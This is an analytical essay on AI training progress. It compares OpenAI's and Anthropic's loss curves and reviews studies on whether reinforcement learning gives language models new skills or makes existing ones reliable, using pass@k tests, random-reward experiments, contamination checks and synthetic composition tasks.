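Anthropic responded to OpenAI on 4 December by publishing its own loss curve, which starts with Claude 1 in 2023. Each company measured loss on its own code, so the slopes are comparable but the levels are not, as the Japanese news site oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) explains. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than in OpenAI's curve, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. The last three points are unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model has a much lower loss than its predecessors and a much higher capability score than Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

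The objection about similar text applies to this curve as much as to OpenAI's. Both companies put great effort into coding and measure loss on code, so more and better code in training could have bent both curves in the same year. The November model's higher capability score is some evidence that its lower loss reflects a real improvement, but this evidence is limited because coding tests contribute to capability scores too.

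Kaplan, who published the curve, sees three drawbacks in using loss to limit AI development. It misses gains from reinforcement learning. Developers can shift the number by changing how they train a model or format the test. And a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The first drawback is also the most relevant to dividing a gain between compute and data, and oaoage lists figures that show its size. The scores come from a variant of Epoch AI's index:

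| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. GPT-4.5 had a larger pretraining run, which gave it a much lower loss than either, but it scores only 10 points higher than GPT-4o. In this comparison, reinforcement learning and longer reasoning therefore raised scores more than a considerable increase in pretraining did. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

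A gain at constant loss can come from better data as well as from reinforcement learning. The experiments with different corpora showed that a better corpus can improve a model's answers while its loss on ordinary text stays the same. For instance, a developer could add a large amount of worked mathematics in mid-training and see almost no change in the model's loss on the developer's own code. Two models with equal losses predict the held-out text equally well, but they may have learned quite different things from the rest of their training.

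Ivanov's data suggest that roughly half of the recent progress in the best open models happened without any improvement in loss. He predicted each model's score on Epoch AI's index from its base model's log-perplexity and its release date, with a good fit (R² = 0.90). At constant perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0), which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open models. As in the other regressions, the date term is hard to interpret because it combines RL tasks, RL compute, methods and any data that improves answers more than it improves prediction. The other half of the progress isn't purely compute-driven either, since better text and better methods also lower perplexity. Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to closed models.

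The puzzle was reversed in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began to fall much faster but neither Epoch AI's index nor a similar one from METR showed a break. On 5 December, three METR researchers proposed an explanation in a research note, which METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. According to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), they suggest that models differ both in how well they predict the next token and in how effectively they use many output tokens to work through a problem. Loss measures only the first ability, while the two indices depend on both because they let a model write as much as it needs.

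On this hypothesis, OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from better use of output tokens, while the loss stayed flat. In 2026 prediction improved quickly. Because the indices continued on a straight line, progress in using output tokens must have slowed at about the same time. This would be a coincidence, though not an absurd one if OpenAI had moved people and chips back to pretraining. One could test the hypothesis by giving old and new models the same low limit on output tokens. If it is correct, the 2026 models should show the acceleration that the indices lack.

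A simpler explanation for the mismatch would be training on more code like OpenAI's own. That would lower the loss on that code and do little for a broad index, which matches the two records. But OpenAI's models made exceptional progress in mathematics during 2026, so the lower loss is unlikely to be only an artefact. Both explanations may be partly right, and we can't tell from the published figures how much each contributes.

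### How much compute the Claude models used

On the day Anthropic published its loss curve, co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the company's 2026 models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. Public estimates had typically been too high.

If outsiders overestimate the compute of recent models in particular, the regressions will attribute gains from data or method to compute. With Mertens and colleagues' slope, a fivefold overestimate for one model wrongly attributes 0.55 in log-odds to compute, almost as much as all the shared progress they found in two years. Random errors have the opposite effect, because they weaken the estimated relation between compute and score, which lowers b and so inflates the estimated yearly gain, 10^(g/b).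 In the earlier example, lowering b from 6 to 5 and raising g from 5 to 6 would increase the multiplier from 6.8 to 16.

Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, though he still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His judgement carries more weight than an outside regression because Anthropic knows its own compute. His claim conflicts with the finding that compute explains 80% to 90% of frontier performance, though that finding covers models released up to March 2025. But he may well be counting better data as algorithmic progress, as the literature usually does, in which case his claim is compatible with Millidge's view.

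The ceiling of 10²⁶ FLOP alone does not show how much training compute grew. If a company's best model took 10²⁵ FLOP one year and 9 × 10²⁵ the next, both would be below the ceiling despite the ninefold increase. Calculating the compute-driven gain would require compute totals for successive models, split into pretraining and reinforcement learning, which Anthropic has not published.

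## Whether reinforcement learning adds skills or makes existing ones reliable

OpenAI used reinforcement learning (RL) and longer reasoning to get from GPT-4o to o1, with no change in pretraining loss. RL may have taught the model to solve new kinds of problems, or it may have made the model solve nearly every time problems it already solved occasionally. In the second case, the skills came from the text used in pretraining and mid-training.

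The usual test is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts, so pass@1 is its ordinary accuracy. If the base model, given enough attempts, solves everything the RL-trained model solves, RL made existing skills reliable. The test shows whether the gain needed skills the base model lacked, but not whether RL compute or RL tasks produced the gain.

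### How researchers estimate pass@k

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 1% of its attempts at a problem will solve it at least once in 256 attempts about 92% of the time. Someone who measured only pass@1 would conclude that the model can't solve the problem.

Making exactly k attempts and checking for a success gives a noisy estimate. Researchers instead make a larger number of attempts, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

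pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. With 10 attempts, 2 of them correct, and k = 3, it is 56/120, so pass@3 is 0.53. Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula would give 0.49, and this shortcut comes out too low on average. The estimator has no such bias. When k equals n, however, it records only whether any attempt succeeded, so the right-hand end of a pass@k curve is also its noisiest part.

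### Base models given hundreds of attempts

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. They compared each with a version trained by RL on school and competition problems, using six test sets and up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

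The RL-trained models were ahead at k = 1. The base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Another RL-trained model began nearly 30 points ahead on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, but lost its lead as k increased. The programming and image tests showed the same pattern, although the starting models in those tests had already had some instruction training.

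The RL-trained models also solved largely the same problems as the models they started from. Of the 30 AIME problems, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and its RL-trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

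Yue and colleagues then trained the 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems and followed its progress on those and on 821 similar ones that they had held out:

| Training steps | Pass@1, training problems (%) | Pass@1, held-out problems (%) | Pass@256, held-out problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
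| 450 | 42.5 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The first 150 steps of reinforcement learning more than doubled accuracy on held-out problems but barely changed pass@256. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the held-out ones, and pass@256 fell by 4 points. At 128 problems per step, the model had by then been trained on each problem about 29 times. Part of the drop in pass@256 may therefore be due to overfitting to a small set of problems, which a developer with a larger set could avoid.

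The evidence that RL narrows the range of problems a model can solve is weaker than the evidence that RL fails to widen it. Yue and colleagues compared six RL algorithms. With one, Reinforce++, the trained model scored about half a point above the base model at k = 256 on all three sets of problems. None of the six produced a large gain at that value of k.

Distillation did add skills. A Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, scored well above its base model on pass@k at every k. The pass@k test can therefore detect new skills, which in this case came from outside information in DeepSeek-R1's answers.

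Yue and colleagues also calculated how probable the RL-trained model's answers were under the base model. The answers had low perplexity, like those the base model readily produces itself. This evidence is thin, because it covers only two AIME problems and perplexity averages over all the tokens in an answer. Suppose the two models differ only on three decisive tokens in a 1,000-token answer, and the base model is fifty times less likely to choose each of them. The perplexity would be only about 1% higher under the base model, but the base model would be 125,000 times less likely to produce the whole answer.

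### A replication with thirty problems

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, repeated the comparison for about three dollars, using Qwen3-14B before and after 200 steps of RL on mathematics. Pass@1 rose by 2.1 points and pass@4 through pass@16 by about 4.8 points, but pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. The ten problems the starting model had never solved remained unsolved, and Verma cancelled a longer run because of this result.

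With 30 problems, the 3.4-point fall means the model solved 19 instead of 20, which could easily be chance. Ten unsolved problems are also too few to rule out a modest expansion. The starting model had a thinking mode, so it had probably already been through RL, and a second round might have less to add.

The trained model did get worse on AIME, where its score in thinking mode fell from 46% to 22%. A similar model kept its score when Verma trained only a small set of added parameters. Some of the narrowing that people attribute to RL may therefore depend on how training changes the parameters.

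Verma also measured where RL had changed the model's predictions, using 2,048 tokens of mathematical text. The half of the tokens where the starting model was least certain accounted for 99.8% of the change. This fits the idea that RL mostly makes the model favor one of several options that already had substantial probability. But the starting model had written the text, so the measurement could not detect new steps that only the trained model would write. Tokens that already had a probability near 1 also had little room to rise.

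### Longer training and other starting points

The best-known contrary claim concerns ProRL, a training recipe published in 2025 that its developers say expands what a model can do. As Verma describes it, ProRL runs for more steps, uses a broad range of tasks and periodically resets the reference model. The reference model is an earlier copy of the model, and training discourages the model from straying from it. Verma didn't test the developers' claim and regards the question as open.

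*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) tries to reconcile the two findings. It argues that RL at first favours solutions the model is already likely to produce, which can narrow its range, and that prolonged training then encourages exploration and widens it. One possible reason is that once every rollout on the easier tasks succeeds, the remaining learning comes from hard tasks, where a rare success has a large effect. The continuing decline in Yue and colleagues' run doesn't refute this, because 450 steps on 2,000 similar problems is a much narrower programme than ProRL's.

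Even if ProRL does add skills, only a longer run on the old tasks could show that the extra compute was responsible.

The effect of RL also depends on the starting model. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) cites experiments in which Bansal and colleagues (2026) applied RL to models taken from the middle of pretraining. Direct RL could raise both pass@1 and pass@k at larger k. When the researchers first trained the model to imitate worked examples, RL mainly narrowed the range of its answers. A finding that RL only adds reliability may therefore apply only to one order of training stages.

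Qu's own experiments show both outcomes within a single set-up. Small models had to apply a series of simple operations to strings of digits, a kind of task that also bears on whether RL can combine skills taught separately. RL raised one version of Qwen3-1.7B from 6% to 45% on pass@1 and from 18% to 48% on pass@64. It raised a version with more preparation from 75% to 99% on pass@1 and from 89% to 100% on pass@64. RL mainly improved the first attempt of the more prepared version, which could already solve most problems within 64 attempts, but it also increased the share of problems that the less prepared version could solve within 64 attempts.

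### Rare skills and absent ones

No finite number of failed attempts can prove that a model lacks a skill. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as 0.3% (the upper 95% limit). Conversely, Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would produce a correct solution given an astronomical number of attempts. The claim that "the base model can already do this" is therefore meaningful only with a stated limit on attempts.

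A model makes far more attempts during RL than during testing. Yue and colleagues' training run generated about 460,000 rollouts. A useful approach that appears once in 10,000 attempts would usually be missing from 1,024 attempts at one problem, but it would appear about 46 times during training, and each success could make the next more likely.

Qu observed almost exactly this in a small Gemma model from Google, which failed all 9,600 attempts at 150 held-out problems before RL. After RL, it solved 48% of them on the first attempt, averaged over three runs, and 50% within 64 attempts. The skill may not have been new, because Qu found that before RL the model had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 attempts, and 9,600 straight failures on the held-out problems would be unsurprising.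 Two Qwen models with the same preparation also started at zero on the held-out problems, and RL did not improve them.

Whether a gain counts as reliability or as a new skill can also depend on the length of the task. Suppose a job has 20 steps and the model gets each right half the time. It completes the job about once in a million attempts, so pass@1,024 is roughly 0.1%. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the whole job 36% of the time. It has learned no new step, yet it can now do a job that it previously could not complete in any practical number of attempts. The mathematics problems in these studies are short compared with the office and programming work that developers now train for, so even if RL only improves reliability on those problems, similar improvements could substantially increase how much of the longer work models can complete.

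### Lucky guesses

Guessing also helps more when k is large. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. The base model probably benefits more than the RL-trained one, because its answers are more varied. A crossing at k = 1,024 on AIME is therefore weak evidence by itself.

Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses explained their result. They read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems, those that a model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems. On AIME, it had one for 5 of 6, leaving out one unclear case, and the RL-trained model had one for 4 of 6. They also removed 12 AIME problems that the model could sometimes get right without any reasoning,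 and the curves for the remaining 18 looked much the same. Luck hardly matters in programming, since a program has to pass every test, and the curves crossed there too. This is the best reason to think that guessing doesn't explain the result.

### Longer answers

RL often makes a model write more before it answers, so some of the gain may come from extra computation at answer time. For example, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) raised the limit on answer length from about 8,000 to 16,000 tokens during training. Within 500 training steps, the average answer grew from 4,000 to around 6,500 tokens and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Both then levelled off.

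Comparing models at equal output tokens would account for differences in answer length. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving a problem with a 1,000-token answer, and its RL-trained version has a 25% chance with a 3,000-token answer. The base model can make three independent attempts with the same number of tokens, which gives it a 27% chance (1 − 0.9³) of solving the problem at least once, so RL's advantage disappears. Yue and colleagues set the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer for both models, but counted attempts rather than tokens. If the RL-trained models wrote longer answers, the base models would have caught up even sooner in a comparison by tokens.

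This calculation can overstate the base model's usefulness, because its three attempts give a 27% success rate only if something can pick out the correct answer. That is easy when a program can run tests or check a proof. But a person who asks for legal advice gets three conflicting opinions and has no grader to choose among them, so an RL-trained model that is right more often on its first attempt is a real improvement for them.

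The opposite bias is also possible. A base model may stop early because it never learned to keep checking its work, and giving it more short attempts won't fix that. A fairer test would also prompt the base model to reason for as long as the RL-trained model does. If that closed the gap, RL would have taught a habit of using more tokens, which would fit METR's suggestion about OpenAI's progress in 2024 and 2025.

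### Rewards without information

Another test is to remove the information from the RL reward and see how much of the gain remains. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, with several kinds of reward. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
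|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The starting model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (the program tossed a coin) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

The random rewards didn't depend on whether an answer was right, so the model can't have learned from them which answers or methods are correct. Its improvement must come from skills it already had, from the wording of the problems or from chance. This reasoning doesn't apply to the rewards for wrong answers, because many of those answers were close to the truth and the model had to produce a readable answer to earn a reward.

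The random-reward run works like a placebo in a medical trial, with the same problems and training procedure but rewards that don't depend on whether the answer is correct. On MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by less than 8 points more than random rewards did. Correct rewards had a clear advantage on the 2025 AIME, whose questions postdate the training data of all the tested models. The other rewards changed the score on that test by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

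Much of the change was in how the model wrote its answers. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its answers and then made up the output, since it couldn't run the code. Those answers were still right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for answers without code. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share with code to 96%. If accuracy had stayed at 61% with code and 28% without, this shift alone would have added about 10 points, nearly half the gain.

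Changing the prompt could achieve much of this gain without any training, so that much of it was not a new skill. When Shao and colleagues made the model begin every answer with a sentence saying it would use Python, its score rose by 15 points. Their web page *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports another prompt that raised the score by 19.4 points over the default.

### How random rewards can change a model at all

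Shao and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards, which one would expect to cancel out, to a safety limit in GRPO, the RL algorithm they used. The limit restricts how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Once the probability is outside that range, GRPO uses only rewards that would bring it back.

For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limit works equally in both directions. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so the limit never pushes that token down but does push it back up whenever it falls too far. Over many updates, the model's most likely tokens become even more likely. In runs without the limit, Shao and colleagues saw no consistent improvement over 650 steps, and scores rose or fell by chance.

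Researchers still disagree about this account. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that training of this kind mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews three rival explanations: the limit in GRPO, test questions in the training data, and the strength of the starting model. It cites a study that concluded the limit's effect was too small to matter, and describes the question as unresolved.

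### Remembered test questions

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) traced part of the effect to contamination. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% of the truncated problems correctly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in 2025, after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any. Qwen's training data must have included many of the MATH-500 problems, often with solutions.

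The question format also made the starting score misleadingly low. Qwen's base models do much worse when questions are formatted as a chat. With plain questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored about as well before RL as it did after, so much of the apparent gain came from adapting to the chat format.

Wu and colleagues had a program generate arithmetic problems with up to 20 steps, so that no model could have memorised them. They trained the model on 700 problems and tested it on 300, with partial credit for answers close to the right one. Correct rewards produced steady progress, and the model eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the starting model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains at most, and rewarding wrong answers soon ruined performance.

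Wu and colleagues' experiment doesn't quite support their conclusion that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards. By their account, GRPO's limit strengthens whatever the model is already confident about, and on the long arithmetic problems a typical token had a probability of only about 0.5. Confidence can come from memorised answers, but it could also come from a well-practised skill.

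Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, found gains that memorised answers are unlikely to explain. They compared two stages of the same 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, one from the end of pretraining and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. Both learned from identical rollouts with identical random rewards, in 16 runs for each combination:

| Source of the rollouts | Model trained | Starting score (%) | Average gain (points) | Best final score (%) |
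|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pretraining | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

The highest scores are the best of 16 runs, and the average gains are much smaller. Still, the later model gained more from both sets of rollouts. It had trained on only 5 billion more tokens, about 0.1% of the text OLMo 2 had processed by then, so the extra compute can hardly explain the difference. The more likely cause is the new text, a small amount of well-chosen data which made possible a gain that appeared only during RL. Anyone who compared scores before and after RL would have attributed the gain to RL.

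Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens, leaving only an instruction to solve a mathematics problem step by step. In the best of 32 runs, a model from later in mid-training rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. Choosing the best run by score uses the answer key, but it supplies at most five bits of information. That is far too little to teach arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the model.

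### One family of models

Shao and colleagues trained eight further models with the same rewards. The general Qwen2.5 models improved with most of them, including the rewards for wrong answers. The Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse unless the reward was informative. Two methods that other researchers had tested mainly on Qwen, one of them RL on a single example, also mostly failed on models outside the Qwen family. Models from one family share much of their training data, so RL has similar behaviors to strengthen in each. Qwen2.5-Math does better when it writes Python and makes up the output. The finished OLMo 2 model never writes code for these problems, and Qwen2.5-7B gets worse results when it writes code.

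This also calls for caution about Yue and colleagues' results, which rely heavily on Qwen2.5. A base model that has memorised solutions may reproduce them in one attempt out of a hundred, giving it a high pass@k that doesn't reflect reasoning. In Wu and colleagues' test, Qwen2.5-7B completed 21% of the MATH-500 problems and 13% of the 2024 AIME problems word for word. But it completed only one of 272 questions from Minerva, the benchmark on which the 32-billion-parameter base model had its 9-point lead. The curves also crossed for Llama 3.1, which had memorised much less. Contamination probably inflates some of the base models' scores at large k, but it is unlikely to be the main reason they catch up.

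## Experiments in which every training example is known

Outsiders can't inspect Qwen2.5's training data, so they could only establish that it had memorised test problems by testing it. Even the developer of a frontier model would struggle to prove that trillions of tokens contain no example of a given skill. Some researchers therefore invent skills that no existing text can contain. They teach a model some of these skills, withhold combinations of them, apply RL, and test the model on the withheld combinations.

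Most of these experiments test composition, the ability to combine skills learned separately. If skills can repeat, 25 skills form 625 ordered pairs, 15,625 sequences of three and 390,625 of four. A model that had to practise every sequence would need new data for almost everything it learned. But practising some pairs might teach it to combine skills in general, and then a modest set of tasks would help with many sequences outside that set.

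In the strictest experiments, researchers generate all the text and train a model on it from scratch. Other researchers start from a released Llama or Qwen model, whose pretraining data is unknown, and assume that this data doesn't contain the skills they invented for the experiment.

### Twenty-five functions with meaningless names

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 short functions that change a string of letters, for example by reversing it, removing its vowels or doubling every character. They gave the functions meaningless names such as func_16. They showed Llama 3.1 8B Instruct the code of one function at a time, asked it to work out the result for a given string, and kept the correct answers. They then deleted the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so it had to memorise what each function does.

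For the next stage they split the functions into two groups. The model practised on functions from one group, seeing only their names, and the test used functions from the other. It had learned every function in the test, but it had not practised combining them. The results depended on the kind of practice:

| Practice | Accuracy on pairs (%) | Accuracy on sequences of three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | under 25 | about 5 |
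| Supervised training on pairs | 15 | at most 2.6 |
| RL on pairs | 64 | 27 |

RL on pairs also raised accuracy on sequences of four from about 1% to 15%. On sequences of five, the RL-trained model's lead over the starting model grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. In Yue and colleagues' mathematics tests, by contrast, the lead disappeared as attempts increased.

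The supervised method was rejection fine-tuning. In each of several rounds, the model attempts the problems, a program discards the wrong answers, and the model trains on the correct ones. Both methods used the same problems, but not necessarily the same amount of compute. One possible reason RL did better is that it also makes the behaviour in failed attempts less likely.

The new ability still weakened quickly as sequences got longer. If the 64% accuracy on pairs meant an 80% chance of getting each function right, accuracy should have reached 51% on sequences of three and 41% on sequences of four. The model no longer ignored part of the sequence, and most of its remaining failures were mistakes in carrying out a single function. String length may explain these mistakes. Several functions lengthen the string, so later steps often had to handle strings longer than the 3 to 10 characters used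 in the first stage of training. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), a later study with similar functions, supports this explanation. On sequences of four, its best model reached about 50% with all the functions and 61% with only those that keep the string's length unchanged.

It is less certain that RL created the ability to combine functions. Llama's pretraining data surely included a lot of ordinary code with nested function calls. The first stage then trained it on 116,000 answers that each dealt with one function, which may have taught it to stop after one. Before RL, over half of its failures on sequences of three functions came from ignoring the combination. RL may therefore have restored a behavior that the first stage had suppressed.

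This objection doesn't apply to *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies*, which pretrained a Transformer on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, so its training data was fully known. After RL that rewarded only the final answer, the model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. With rejection fine-tuning, performance improved early and then levelled off, much as it had for Yuan and colleagues.

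### Carrying the ability to another task

Yuan and colleagues also tested their models on Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target using each of the given numbers at most once. For example, 95, 14 and 18 can make 99 as 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17% of the three-number puzzles. RL on single string functions raised this to about 20%, and RL that included pairs raised it to 35%, although the RL contained no Countdown puzzles. A model that had the same string practice but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

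The extra 18 points are a data-driven gain on a task that the new data didn't cover, which is the kind of transfer Reed doubts. But the transfer was limited, since the best model solved only about 6% of problems with four numbers.

A model that handles longer problems may have learned to reuse parts of earlier solutions, or only to keep going for longer. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, separated these possibilities by representing each Countdown solution as a tree of smaller calculations. After RL, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had practised on and used tree shapes absent from their training, which suggests that they were reusing parts of earlier solutions. They learned balanced calculations such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and remained unreliable when most of the nesting was on the right, as in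 a − (b ÷ (c + d)). RL can therefore prepare a model much better for some problems than for others with the same number of steps.

### Memory and reading as separate skills

In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) used invented people instead of invented functions. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to answer questions from biographies it had memorised and, separately, from facts supplied in the prompt. The combined task required both kinds of information. For example, the prompt might name a company's new chief editor, and the model would have to recall the editor's business partner and the partner's occupation.

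Each question follows a path of relations, such as editor, partner, occupation. The easiest test used paths from the training questions but asked about different people. A harder test combined relations from the training questions into new paths. The hardest test included at least one relation that no training question had used, although the model had the necessary facts.

| Training | Familiar paths (%) | New paths (%) | Unpractised relation (%) |
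|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate skills | 35.2 | 28.2 | 24.1 |
| Supervised, combined task | 90.3 | 76.3 | 18.4 |
| Supervised, separate skills, then RL on the combined task | 73.1 | 60.9 | 50.9 |
| Supervised, separate skills and combined task together | 80.1 | 62.9 | 43.3 |

Supervised training on 181,000 combined questions gave excellent results on familiar paths but the worst results on the hardest test. When the model had first learned the two skills separately, RL with only 12,800 combined questions more than doubled the score on that test. The resulting model stayed ahead of the pre-RL model at up to 512 attempts per question. When supervised training on the combined task came first, RL mostly amplified abilities the model already had, and the pre-RL model caught up at about 32 attempts. RL also achieved little when the model had learned only one of the two skills.

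In repeated runs by Cheng and colleagues, models that started with the separate skills had a large advantage after RL only on unpractised relations, where they averaged 48.8%, compared with 31.5% for models that started with the combined task. Their lead was small on familiar paths (83.1% to 80.3%), and they were slightly behind on new paths made of familiar relations (66.3% to 67.5%). These results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that RL builds new combinations only if the model has first mastered the components.

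The last row of the table is also some evidence against the view that only RL can teach composition. Supervised training on a mixture of separate and combined questions came within 8 points of RL on the hardest test and did better than RL on the other two. Cheng and colleagues consider that mixture less realistic because examples of a complex task are hard to collect, but this objection would be weaker if a stronger model could write the examples.

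### How much prior exposure RL needs

Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, controlled the entire training process. They pretrained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on 10 billion tokens of generated word problems. For each problem, a program chose a set of interdependent quantities and turned them into a story, for example about animals in a zoo. The number of arithmetic operations set the difficulty. An answer counted as correct only if every intermediate step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

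Pretraining covered problems of 2 to 10 operations. On those problems, RL improved accuracy on the first attempt but not pass@128. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, which the model could solve only occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on problems of 15 to 20 operations, by up to 42 points. RL on problems that were much too hard brought no such gain. Zhang and colleagues argue that these results reconcile the conflicting studies of real models. In their view, Yue and colleagues saw no new skills because they used kinds of problems that pretraining had covered well.

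To measure how much pretraining exposure RL needs, Zhang and colleagues pretrained models on problems of up to 20 operations in one story setting, but only on the simplest problems, with two operations, in a second setting. RL then used both settings equally, again with up to 20 operations. When the second setting made up 0% or 0.1% of the pretraining data, RL failed to extend the model's skill to it. At 1%, RL worked even on the hardest problems, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points. But pretraining used 10 billion tokens, so even 1% gave the model a lot of practice with two-operation problems, about 100 million tokens.

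They also divided a fixed compute budget between RL and mid-training on worked solutions, using problems of 11 to 14 operations for both. A large share of mid-training with a little RL gave the best first attempts on problems of that difficulty, while a large share of RL was better for problems of 15 to 20 operations. On those harder problems, the combination beat RL alone by about 11 points. Because the budget was fixed, more compute can't explain that advantage. The difference in method doesn't fully explain it either, because a worked solution contains more outside information than a grader's verdict.

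### Tasks the model never solves

If every rollout fails, a model learns nothing from the usual RL methods. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, created this situation with a path-finding task. Ten branches, each ten points long, lead out from a central point. The model receives a list of connections and must give the path from the centre to a named end point. A model that could reliably follow a branch, but picked the branch at random, would succeed one time in ten. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never succeeded, so it presumably couldn't reliably follow a branch.

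Standard RL stayed at zero, and so did three methods with features that should help when rewards are rare, such as credit for intermediate steps or encouragement to vary the answers. Two of the three were slower than standard RL, and they stayed at zero even when run about five times as long.

Adding an equal number of smaller graphs, with five branches of five points, solved the problem. A model trained with standard RL on this mixture reached about 85% on the large graphs, and one trained on the smaller graphs alone reached about 65%. This is an unusually clear data-driven gain because the training tasks changed while the algorithm stayed the same.

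Some easier tasks did not help. Training on graphs with two long branches taught the model to check two branches and then answer, while training on graphs with five very short branches taught it to look the answer up in the list. Neither method works on a large graph. But training on a mix of all the sizes also succeeded, so a developer with a varied set of tasks may not need to know in advance which ones will help.

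The string experiments in *Compositional Self-Improvement* gave a similar result. Direct RL on sequences of four functions stayed below 3%. A supervised warm-up on combinations reached about 40%, and RL then raised this to about 50%. Direct RL had twice the token budget, so the extra compute did not make up for the lack of examples of combinations.

### A gain that appears only during RL

Earlier training data can also determine how much a model gains from RL when its starting score is well above zero. Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic in which code symbols replaced the numbers 0 to 10. Some problems gave a starting number and asked for the result of several steps, while others gave the result and asked for the starting number. Worked solutions showed the model how to reason forwards from the start, backwards from the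 result, or both. All three versions scored about 80% on problems of 2 to 5 steps. These are their scores on problems of 6 to 9 steps:

| Methods in the worked solutions | Before RL (%) | After RL on 2–5 steps (%) | After RL on 6–9 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backwards only | 24.5 | 18.4 | 50.8 |
| Forwards only | 57.0 | 48.0 | 58.3 |
| Both | 47.0 | 60.0 | 95.7 |

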